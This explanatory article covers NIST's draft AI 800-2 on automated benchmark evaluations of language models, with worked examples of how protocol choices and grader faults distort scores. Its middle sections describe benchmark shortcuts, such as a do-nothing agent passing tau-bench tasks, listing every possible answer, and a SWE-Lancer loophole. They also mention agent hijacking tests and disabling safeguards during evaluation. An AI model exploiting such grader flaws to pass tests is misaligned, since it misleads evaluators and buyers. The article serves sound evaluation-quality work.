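# NIST AI 800-2: the US draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models

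## What the draft is and who wrote it

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is a draft guide to testing language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, released it on 30 January 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote it. The guide contains nine voluntary practices for choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. NIST labels it an "initial public draft", meaning the first version released for comment before any final one.

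CAISI wrote the draft because the field has few settled practices. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement that came with the draft, NIST describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Yet organizations increasingly use automated benchmarks to decide which AI systems to buy and deploy, particularly when time or resources are short, as Smith (2026) notes in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

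### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called test items, with a method for scoring the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 200 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The evaluator's software sends the questions to the model, picks the letter out of each reply and compares it with the answer key. If 120 letters match, the model scores 60%. This is the usual accuracy figure, which NIST describes as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items.

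Other tasks need different scoring. For a programming task, the software can run the model's code and check whether it behaves correctly. An open-ended request, such as one for a summary of a legal dispute, has many acceptable answers, so evaluators often give the reply to a second language model, called an LLM judge, with a rubric that lists what a good answer contains. These methods all count as automated evaluation because no person judges each answer.

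Some benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps to complete a task. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and memory and runs the model in a loop. A trial is one attempt at one test item, and the transcript is the full record of what the model received, wrote and did.

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same 200 questions and publish different scores without either making a mistake. Some of the difference is due to chance, since most models choose their words partly at random and may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. In many cases, more of it is due to the evaluation protocol. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines the protocol as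 the full set of operational procedures in an evaluation. These cover which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. Government institutes built the guide largely on the NIST draft.

The number of attempts shows how much a single setting can matter. Say the model has a 60% chance of success on every question and each attempt is independent of the last. One evaluator allows a single attempt and reports about 60%. Another allows three attempts and counts a question as solved if any of them succeeds. The model now fails only when all three attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so this evaluator reports about 94%. (If the model instead always solves the same 120 questions and always fails the other 80, both evaluators report 60%. No fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.)

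Smaller choices also affect scores. A strict grader that expects a bare "B" will mark "The answer is B" as wrong. An evaluator who leaves web search on gives the model a chance to find the answers online. This is a form of contamination, which means a model's exposure to test items or answers, whether in training or during the test. According to Smith, CAISI singles out internet access as a particularly important decision for this reason. Evaluators also differ in how much they adjust prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. Researchers call this elicitation, and CAISI calls it performance optimization in the draft. Company blogs and leaderboards often publish a score without most of these details, so readers can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or more favorable test conditions.

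Evaluators who agree on every setting can still disagree about what the number means. A test's construct is the ability it is supposed to measure; the International Network's example is a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. Construct validity is how well the test measures that ability, and external validity is how well the result holds in real use. The 200 chemistry questions might be a fair test of textbook knowledge but a poor guide to how much the model would help in a laboratory. NIST also points out that an accuracy figure can describe performance on the fixed set of questions in the test or estimate performance on the larger population of similar questions. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, defines the two quantities separately.

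### Who wrote it

CAISI began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration placed within NIST. The institute tested models before their release with its British counterpart, and it started the series of documents that includes the 2026 draft. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which reached its second public draft in January 2025, covers the harm people might do with powerful general-purpose models. AI 800-2 covers a narrower and more technical subject, the automated benchmark testing of language models.

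According to NIST, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, removing "safety" from the name. The next month the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, in which the president tasked CAISI with working with leading American AI developers. Smith connects several of the center's projects with the plan: evaluations of national security risks, guidance on secure deployment, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. CAISI has also evaluated models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer.

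NIST says the nine practices draw on CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones) with American AI organizations, and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. CAISI wrote the guidance and also runs the kind of test it describes, so its staff know where such tests go wrong. Outsiders can also check CAISI's published evaluations against its own advice.

The center changed its name again in autumn 2026 because the federal government was rebranding AI as "super intelligence." Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, reported in September that President Trump was trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. An executive order also called for the new term, and Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, described in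 mid-October how NASA was hurrying to change its communications and digital systems to comply. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, wrote in November that the federal government had adopted the term, although some experts call it more aspirational than accurate.

NIST's CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The press was using the new name by 28 October, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covered DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. "SI" in a recent NIST title therefore means what the agency called "AI" a few months earlier. The January draft uses the name CAISI, which is still a convenient name for the center at any date.

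Under its new name the center has six tasks, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of these systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
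- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities, including backdoors, and for foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate evaluation work with other federal bodies, among them the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against regulation of American technology that the government regards as burdensome.

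A guide to benchmark testing fits best under the first task. It is also relevant to the next three, because they all depend on test results that other people can trust.

### Release, comments and current status

NIST opened a 60-day comment period with the release and closed it on 31 March 2026. Anyone could email feedback in any form, from a marked-up copy of the draft to a list of bullet points. CAISI welcomed input on any part of the document and named six subjects in particular:

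- how useful and how important the practices and principles are, in general or for particular uses and audiences;
- which important practices are missing, within the document's scope;
- which practices are already established and which are still emerging;
- what is wrong, unclear or otherwise problematic;
- which other common terms the glossary should define, or the field should standardize;
- when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other ways of evaluating a system.

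The third subject reflects the draft's distinction between emerging and settled practices. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), CAISI classes releasing transcripts and measuring a system's worst-case behavior as emerging practices. An evaluator who skips either one is not yet departing from a settled norm.

CAISI said it does not plan to publish the feedback, though it warned that emails and attachments may be subject to public disclosure. The public record therefore consists largely of comments that their authors chose to post, including those from Princeton, a civil rights coalition and a small standards group. Nobody outside the government can count how many commenters supported a given practice, or check later whether CAISI answered the main objections.

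As of early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news includes no revised or final version of AI 800-2. It does include other CAISI publications since the draft, namely AI 800-3 (on the statistics of model evaluations), AI 800-4 (on practices and challenges after a system's deployment), and several assessments of individual models. The International Network's July 2026 guide still links to the initial public draft.

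A final version may have a different number. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems as SP 2400-102e2026; an earlier edition with the same title was NIST AI 100-2e2025. By that pattern AI 800-2 would become SP 2400-802, but this is only a guess, because SP 2400-801 covers a different subject from AI 800-1. SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), is a draft dated 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. It concerns uplift, the extra help that a person gets from an AI system compared with, for example, an internet search. CAISI said in January that it expected to write voluntary guidelines for further types of evaluation, and the uplift draft looks like one of them. Until a replacement appears, the January text of AI 800-2 is the version to cite, and its practices remain preliminary.

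### Audience, scope and the nine practices

NIST says the draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop AI systems, deploy them or evaluate them as third parties. It also invited comments from people who only read evaluation reports, such as business decision-makers and procurement specialists. The guidance is voluntary, but a purchaser can write its practices into a contract. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency of the federal government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. The agreement gives CAISI a way to reach buyers, but it does not make the draft binding on anyone.

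The draft covers only part of AI testing. In its introduction, which Princeton quotes, CAISI says that the draft "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities" and that many of the practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. A capability is what a model can do, which is separate from what it tends to do when nobody has asked for its best effort and from how much damage it causes when it fails.

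The draft also covers agents. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) calls the draft's treatment of them thorough, noting that it includes the scaffold as a setting to document, limits on an agent's time, cost and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and rules for when to stop an open-ended task. The draft refers to agent benchmarks including AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit known software flaws.

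CAISI acknowledges in the draft that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". According to Smith's summary, CAISI considers them best suited to tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less suited to subjective or changing tasks or to work that a person and a model do together. For example, a benchmark can measure how many known software flaws an agent exploits, but finding out whether a chatbot helps nurses make better decisions requires a study with nurses.

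The nine practices fall into three groups, and the draft also has a glossary. Practices 1.1 and 1.2 cover setting objectives and choosing a benchmark, 2.1 to 2.4 cover implementing and running the test, and 3.1 to 3.3 cover analysis and reporting. Princeton's comment names or describes eight of the nine. The entry for Practice 2.2 is an inference from the International Network's guide, whose four steps follow the same order as Practices 2.1 to 2.4 (design the protocol, write the code, run the evaluation and track results, debug).

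| Practice | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Define evaluation objectives | States what the test should measure and how people will use the result |
| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Documents what each benchmark measures and whether it fits the objective directly or only as a proxy |
| 2.1 Design the evaluation protocol | Chooses prompts, tools, budgets, number of trials and scoring |
| 2.2 Write the evaluation code (probable title) | Turns the protocol into working software |
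| 2.3 Run the evaluation and track results | Carries out the test and keeps a record of the results |
| 2.4 Debug the evaluation | Looks for faults in the test that distort the scores |
| 3.1 Analyze the results statistically | Reports uncertainty, for example as a standard error or confidence interval |
| 3.2 Share evaluation details and data | Publishes enough for others to check the result, ideally with item-level scores and transcripts |
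| 3.3 Report qualified claims | Keeps conclusions within what the test can support |

Much of this is ordinary measurement practice that CAISI has applied to language model evaluations. The advice on uncertainty under Practice 3.1 draws on NIST Technical Note 1900, the agency's general guide to expressing measurement uncertainty, and the glossary takes its definition of robustness from an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. The protocol has fewer precedents, because a language model's score can rise just because a question was phrased well, which doesn't happen with an instrument like a thermometer.

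## Choosing what to measure and which benchmark to use

Practices 1.1 and 1.2 cover the decisions an evaluator makes before running any test. Suppose a public rail agency wants an AI assistant to answer passengers' messages, change their bookings and pay refunds under the agency's ticket rules. Several vendors offer one, and all advertise high scores on well-known benchmarks. The agency has to work out which of those scores are relevant and whether it needs its own test.

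### Stating the use and the construct

Smith reports that under Practice 1.1, the agency writes down how it will use the result and which capability it wants to measure. The choice of test depends largely on the use. If the agency wants to pick the best of five assistants, it needs a test hard enough to separate them. A test that all five pass is still informative if the agency is deciding whether an assistant may pay refunds without a clerk's approval, because that decision depends on a pass mark. The score an assistant needs also depends on the use. Princeton University gives the example of an agent with 90% accuracy, which may be fine for helping a human worker but inadequate for working alone.

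The construct needs more care, because "good at customer service" is too vague to test. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers these steps in less detail than the draft, and it calls for a precise operational definition, so that a tester knows what to look for. The agency might define its construct as carrying out a passenger's typed request when the ticket rules allow it, and declining when they don't. This leaves out phone calls, politeness and messages in other languages. The agency should record these exclusions so that nobody later assumes the score covers them.

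The construct also has parts, and a single score would mix together failures in each. An assistant might misunderstand the passenger, misapply the refund rules or send the booking system a date in the wrong format. The International Network recommends measuring such sub-components separately, or at least keeping them from distorting the main score. It also advises evaluators to consider which mistakes matter most to the business. In its example of a hiring tool, one employer mainly wants to avoid missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out unqualified ones. The rail agency similarly has to decide whether it is worse to refuse a valid refund or to pay an invalid one. Plain accuracy weights the two errors equally.

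Average performance may be the wrong thing to measure. In a passage of Practice 1.1 that Princeton quotes, CAISI writes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The best case is relevant to misuse, such as using a model to help write malicious software, because a determined attacker will keep trying until something works. For refunds, the worst case is more relevant. Suppose two assistants each handle 95 of 100 requests correctly, but one passes the other five to a clerk while the second sends five refunds to the wrong bank accounts. Their average scores are the same, but the agency could safely deploy only the first.

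### Whether an automated benchmark suits the question

Table I.1 of the draft separates evaluation tasks that suit automated benchmarks (structured, verifiable and stable ones, in Smith's summary) from those that need another method. Most of what the rail agency wants to know can be tested with a benchmark. A ticket change is a structured task, a tester can verify it by checking the booking database afterward, and the refund rules might change once a year. Judging whether an apology was tactful is a poor fit because it is a matter of opinion. Travel advice during a snowstorm is also a poor fit, because the timetable changes every hour and a fixed answer key would soon be wrong. If clerks will edit the assistant's drafts before sending them, the agency needs a trial with clerks.

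In a mixed case like this one, the decision to automate can push evaluators toward whatever a machine can score easily, a risk the International Network describes. The agency could test refund amounts thoroughly and never test whether passengers understood the explanation. The International Network therefore treats automated grading as a design decision that evaluators should make explicitly, and recommends checking the automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample of answers.

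### Matching a benchmark to the objective

Practice 1.2 then has the agency document how each candidate benchmark relates to that construct. The International Network suggests starting with a survey of public benchmarks, many of which come installed in testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot, and reading some of the test items by hand. It distinguishes three ways in which a benchmark can be relevant, and each calls for different evidence:

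- The benchmark measures the construct directly. For the rail agency, this would be a set of real passenger requests with the agency's own rules and a copy of its booking system. The agency would then check that the requests cover the full range of cases and arrive in the form that passengers use.
- The benchmark is related to the construct in concept. A test built around an airline's ticket rules is an example. The agency would need an argument, based on its use cases and on staff who know the work, that airline and rail requests demand the same skills.
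- The benchmark predicts an outcome of interest, such as the share of conversations that end without a complaint. This relationship is a matter of data. The agency would need several assistants with both benchmark scores and records from live use, and few buyers have that.

Vendors might quote scores on two quite different benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), an agent exchanges messages with a customer played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change records while following a company's written policy. τ-bench has retail and airline versions.

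| | GPQA-Diamond | τ-bench, airline version |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the rail agency's construct | Predictive at best | Related in concept |
| Difficulty | Graduate level | Several steps per task, with rules to apply |
| Saturation | Close to saturated for leading models | Harder to judge, because some answer keys are wrong |
| Number of items | 198 | 50 |
| Contamination risk | Questions and answers are public | Tasks and answers are public |
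| Cost of one pass | 198 single replies | 50 full conversations, plus the simulated customer |

τ-bench is clearly the better choice on construct validity. GPQA-Diamond tests subjects such as organic chemistry, which passengers won't ask about, and it involves no customer, booking system or rules to apply. Models that do well on it often do well elsewhere, so it may have some predictive value, but a vendor should have to show that. τ-bench is still a proxy, because its policy belongs to a fictional airline and its customers are language models, which may be more patient and articulate than a passenger who has just missed a connection.

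A test that is too easy or too hard can't separate the candidate models. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer distinguish between strong models. GPQA-Diamond is nearly saturated, since Google and OpenAI were both reporting scores above 90% by the end of 2025. If one vendor advertises 93% and a rival 91%, the difference is about four questions.

The airline tasks were much harder for earlier systems. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 35% of them. But Princeton found grading errors in τ-bench, and where the answer key is wrong, a correct agent is marked wrong. The benchmark can therefore stop distinguishing between good agents well before their scores reach 100%. A human baseline would help the agency interpret any score. If experienced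 clerks manage only 80% on the same tasks, an assistant at 75% looks rather good.

Both benchmarks are small, and each airline task is worth two percentage points. The variety of the items also matters. All 50 airline tasks rely on the same policy document, so an assistant that misreads one clause could lose points on several tasks. The International Network recommends diverse items for this reason.

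GPQA-Diamond costs far less to run than τ-bench. If an airline conversation takes 20 calls to the model, one pass through τ-bench's airline tasks takes 1,000 calls, not counting those for the simulated customer. Low cost and a long record of published scores probably explain why vendors quote question sets so often, and the International Network counts both as legitimate practical considerations. For the rail agency, they don't make up for GPQA-Diamond's weak connection to the construct it wants to measure. The agency could use τ-bench to narrow five vendors to two or three, and then test those on its own tasks.

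### How common these faults are

The rail agency's difficulty is common. NIST lists construct validity among the open questions in AI measurement, noting that claims about a capability often don't match what the benchmark measured. The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed how researchers build language-model benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 articles that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

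About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended construct, and 32% compared models with a human baseline. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. (*EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that this last figure doesn't make every reported difference noise.)

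The choice of test items was another weak point. In 12% of the benchmarks, researchers took all their items from easily available datasets, and in another 27% they took some that way. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how it handles large numbers. The rail agency would make the same mistake if it built a test from the sample questions on its website's help page, because staff wrote those questions to be easy to answer.

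These percentages are approximate. Most articles had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same article, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as well-known ones, which may be better than average. Bean and colleagues judge one well-known benchmark, GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to be generally valid for grade-school math, but they object to treating its score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. A separate review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which *EvalSafetyGap* summarizes, also found construct-validity failures, along with misaligned incentives and gaming.

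The International Network's guide draws on this work. Several of its instructions on defining a construct and justifying a benchmark repeat the checklist of Bean and colleagues almost word for word.

Agent benchmarks have further problems because they need a working environment and a way to grade the result of the agent's work. Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. The first, *task validity*, is that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. The second, *outcome validity*, is that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular open-source benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

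One of the ten was τ-bench. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state, which after a correct refusal means unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for the GPT-4o agent. Their conference slides, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, list another shortcut, passing a τ-bench task by listing every possible answer.

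Suppose a vendor tells the rail agency that its assistant passes 60% of the airline tasks, or 30 out of 50. An agent that does nothing passes 19. If the assistant passed those same 19, it solved only 11 of the 31 tasks that required it to do something, which is 35%. The agency should ask for the result on each task, or run a do-nothing agent itself as a baseline, which costs almost nothing.

Other benchmarks had errors of similar size. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points because its automated checks missed too many cases. WebArena, a test of web browsing, had smaller errors of about 5%. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a security benchmark the draft refers to, and reduced its overestimate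 by 33 points.

The ten benchmarks were selected for popularity and variety, so they can't show how common such faults are among agent benchmarks generally. But leading AI companies cite them or they won awards at conferences, so even prominent benchmarks can have these faults. One simple test from the checklist that a buyer can use is to look for odd patterns in a trial run. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, those tasks may have a shortcut.

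### Hidden test data and what it costs

Contamination during training is harder for a buyer to detect, because it happens inside the vendor's company. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers spread across the web, and developers train models on web text. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. A model can also benefit from memorizing closely related material, or from practice with the benchmark's format. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, which suggests that part of their original score came from memory.

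An obvious remedy is to keep the test items secret. NIST does this in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) announced on 27 July and its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs. *Data providers* submit a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it. *Model providers* submit AI models, which NIST tests on the hidden data in a closed environment, using the same metrics for every model. Participation is voluntary, but companies can't withhold bad results, because the *AITE Overview* commits NIST to posting results for every submitted system, along with the name of the organization that submitted it.

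The program is still small. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to expand it in four phases, from a "very limited number" of outside tests and models to hundreds of tasks. It started with three tests of image analysis and results from a single unnamed model. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives that model's scores, and lower is better on all three tests. The last column, calculated from NIST's published formulas, shows the score of a program that ignores the images and gives a fixed or random answer.

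| Test | What the model does | Trials | Example model (95% interval) | Ignoring the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Estimates the probability that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genome variant curation | Decides whether all the listed DNA variants are correct | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | Decides whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1.00 |

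On two of the three tests, the model did worse than a program that doesn't use the images. In the quantum dot test (a quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that traps single electrons), the score is the average squared gap between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones. When the correct answer is certain, a program that always answers "one third each" is off by 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, for a score of 0.22. Its score is lower when the correct answer is uncertain. In the genome test, the score is the average of two error rates, so a coin flip gets 0.50.

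The model may be weak at the task or confidently wrong about a particular kind of image, the scoring software may be misreading its replies, or some of the reference labels may be wrong. Anyone could check the files of a public benchmark to find out, but outsiders can read only the specifications for AITE. In the quantum dot test's specification, NIST (2026) reports that an algorithm produced the labels and that four experts independently inspected all of them. For the genome test, NIST (2026) reports that an expert spot-checked the data. These assurances are useful, but outsiders can't verify them.

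NIST publishes enough to allow some checking. In the specification for the public safety test, NIST (2026) weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed event, on the grounds that dispatchers lose time reviewing false alarms. Many emergency services would probably want something closer to the reverse, and because the formula is public, they can see that the score doesn't reflect their priorities. The formula also assumes that only 1% of cases are real events, so a single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score. A score of 0.07 therefore means either that the model raised no false alarms or that NIST calculated the figure in some other way.

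Hiding test data protects against contamination but makes it much harder for outsiders to find faults like those Zhu and colleagues found. They assessed only open-source benchmarks, and a flaw like the one in τ-bench could go unnoticed for years in a hidden test. Secrecy also conflicts with the draft's advice under Practice 3.2 to consider publishing results item by item, since detailed results can reveal the items. NIST could reduce these problems by publishing a few sample items for each test, or by releasing old items when it replaces them.

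Keeping test questions secret also does not remove every form of contamination. Bean and colleagues point out that when developers work for a long time to improve on one benchmark, they gradually select methods that suit that particular benchmark. Developers who can submit new models to the same hidden test and see their scores could do this without seeing a question. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* for the program that readers should not expect results on the program's few tasks to carry over to new data and tasks.

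AITE can't yet help the rail agency choose an assistant, since language tasks are only planned and the current tests involve one reply to a fixed set of inputs, with no conversation or tools. The agency could apply the same idea on a small scale by taking a few hundred past requests, removing passengers' personal details, having clerks agree on the right outcome for each, and keeping the set away from vendors. An independent tester could inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement, which would restore some of the outside checking. NIST has since drafted AI 200-2, guidance on building tests of this kind. According to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the draft sets out a four-stage method for organizations that want their own evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests.

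## How test settings change a score

After choosing a benchmark, the rail agency has to turn it into a working test. Practices 2.1 to 2.3 cover the protocol, the code and the run. The agency will make dozens of small decisions, and several of them can change a score by more than the difference between two vendors' scores.

### The four design principles

CAISI gives four principles for designing a protocol, which Princeton University lists as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization. Comparability lets readers compare scores from different models or dates. External validity means testing under conditions close to real use, and cost control means keeping computing and staff time reasonable. Performance optimization is CAISI's name for elicitation.

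Elicitation can greatly affect a score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, runs experiments on it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes common techniques, such as giving the model a command line, prompting it to break a task into parts, or generating several answers and choosing the best. AISI says research indicates that the gains can match those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power.

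The principles conflict when an evaluator compares two models. Suppose model A scores 70% with one prompt and 72% with another, while model B scores 62% and 78%. If the evaluator uses the first prompt for both models, A wins by eight points. With the second prompt, B wins by six. The evaluator could instead use each model's best prompt, which also puts B ahead, but then the result depends on how hard the evaluator searched for prompts. A developer might spend a week on the prompt for its own new model and an afternoon on the prompt for a rival's. Spending equal effort on both models would reduce this problem, as long as the evaluator tunes the prompts on items that don't count toward the final score.

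The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science resolves part of the conflict by separating how a model produces answers from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the goal is to learn what each model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability.

External validity limits how far this tuning should go. A rail vendor can reasonably optimize its assistant's standing instructions, which ship with the product, but it can't control how passengers write, so a test that tidies their messages would overstate how well the assistant will do. Cost control conflicts with all three other principles, and the International Network considers it an open question whether a cheaper version of an evaluation still counts as good practice.

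### Settings that affect each reply

The wording of a prompt affects whether the model understands the task and whether the grader can read its answer. Princeton researchers found that agents often handle technical failures, such as a timeout, yet fail when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. They think this problem is more widespread than the draft's discussion of prompt sensitivity suggests. For example, an assistant might handle "please cancel my ticket" but fail on "I can't make my train", and a test that used only the first wording would miss the fault.

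Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and a wrong answer 30%, it answers correctly 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.5 and 60% at 2. If the wrong answer is more probable, a low temperature makes the model wrong more often, so lowering the temperature can raise or lower a benchmark score.

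A model's answers still vary a little at a temperature of zero, even though it always takes the most likely token, which should make them repeatable. The International Network attributes this to causes other than sampling, such as the way a provider groups requests into batches.

Reasoning effort determines how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally raises both scores and costs, especially in areas such as advanced mathematics, but scores can stop rising beyond a certain point. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments are described below, allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply, the level at which accuracy on one hard question set reportedly peaks.

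The score can also depend on which company serves the model, particularly when several companies host the same openly available model. One may accept shorter inputs than another and so cut off a long task. Another may use quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and can reduce the quality of its answers. The International Network warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities at different providers, though it gives no figures. A buyer should therefore test the model through the provider it will use.

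Safeguards lower a score when the model refuses an item and the grader counts the refusal as a failure. If a model refuses 20 of 100 security tasks and solves 50 of the other 80, it scores 50% when refusals count as failures and 62.5% when refused items are left out. With the safeguards off, it might score anything from 50% to 70%. A company buying the product needs the result with safeguards on, but an evaluator estimating what the underlying model could do for a determined attacker needs them off. The International Network asks evaluators to justify the choice and to document any attempt to get around the safeguards, including the method and its effect.

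### Scaffolds, tools and internet access

An agent's scaffold can determine whether other settings have any effect. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. McFadyen and colleagues gave agents up to 30 million tokens per attempt, although the smallest context window among their models was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, their scaffold replaced earlier steps with a summary written by the model. Without such summaries, an agent would fill its context window early in a long task, and a larger token budget would help little.

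Tools change what the test measures. A model with a Python interpreter can calculate an answer that it would otherwise have to work out in text, so a mathematics score with tools isn't comparable to one without. Small limits within a tool also matter. In the same experiments, the software ended any tool call that ran for more than 180 seconds, so an agent had to find a faster method or split up the work. A reader told only that the agent had a command line would not know about this limit.

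Internet access can expose a benchmark's answers to an agent, but it can also help the agent legitimately, for example by letting it read a software manual. The International Network advises evaluators to disable internet access where a task doesn't require it. This protects the score from contamination but reduces its external validity if the deployed product can search the web. The rail agency could give its assistant a saved copy of the timetable and ticket rules to consult, without giving it access to the benchmark's answers.

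### Repeated attempts and stopping rules

The evaluator in the chemistry example who allowed three attempts per question was using a measure that researchers call pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts and one success is enough. If a model solves an item with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The same model can get different scores depending on how its attempts are counted. If it solves an item 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30%. Its pass@5 is 83%, because all five attempts fail with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.17. If a majority of the five attempts must succeed, the score is only 16%.

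The formula applies to a single item and can mislead when applied to a benchmark's average. Suppose the model solves half the items 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average on one attempt is again 30%, but its pass@5 is 97% on the easier half and 41% on the harder half. Its overall pass@5 is therefore 69%, instead of the 83% the formula gives for a 30% average.

Pass@*k* makes sense when it is possible to check, in real use, which attempts succeeded. A programmer can run tests on five versions of a function and keep the one that passes. An attacker can usually tell whether an intrusion worked. A rail assistant that pays four refunds to the wrong account before getting the fifth right has not solved the task, so the agency should use the result of a single attempt.

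A related choice is when an attempt ends. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, up to 999 times. After each submission, the software either confirmed only that it had saved the answer or showed whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmission raised the success rate by 9 percentage points without correctness feedback and 25 points with it. The researchers excluded the multiple-choice questions, where a model could have worked through the options. Another rule ended an attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row, because models tended to repeat themselves.

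Even without feedback, the model got credit if any of its submissions was correct. This is generous, because a real user who receives several answers may not know which to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, models kept their correct answers and the rates didn't change.

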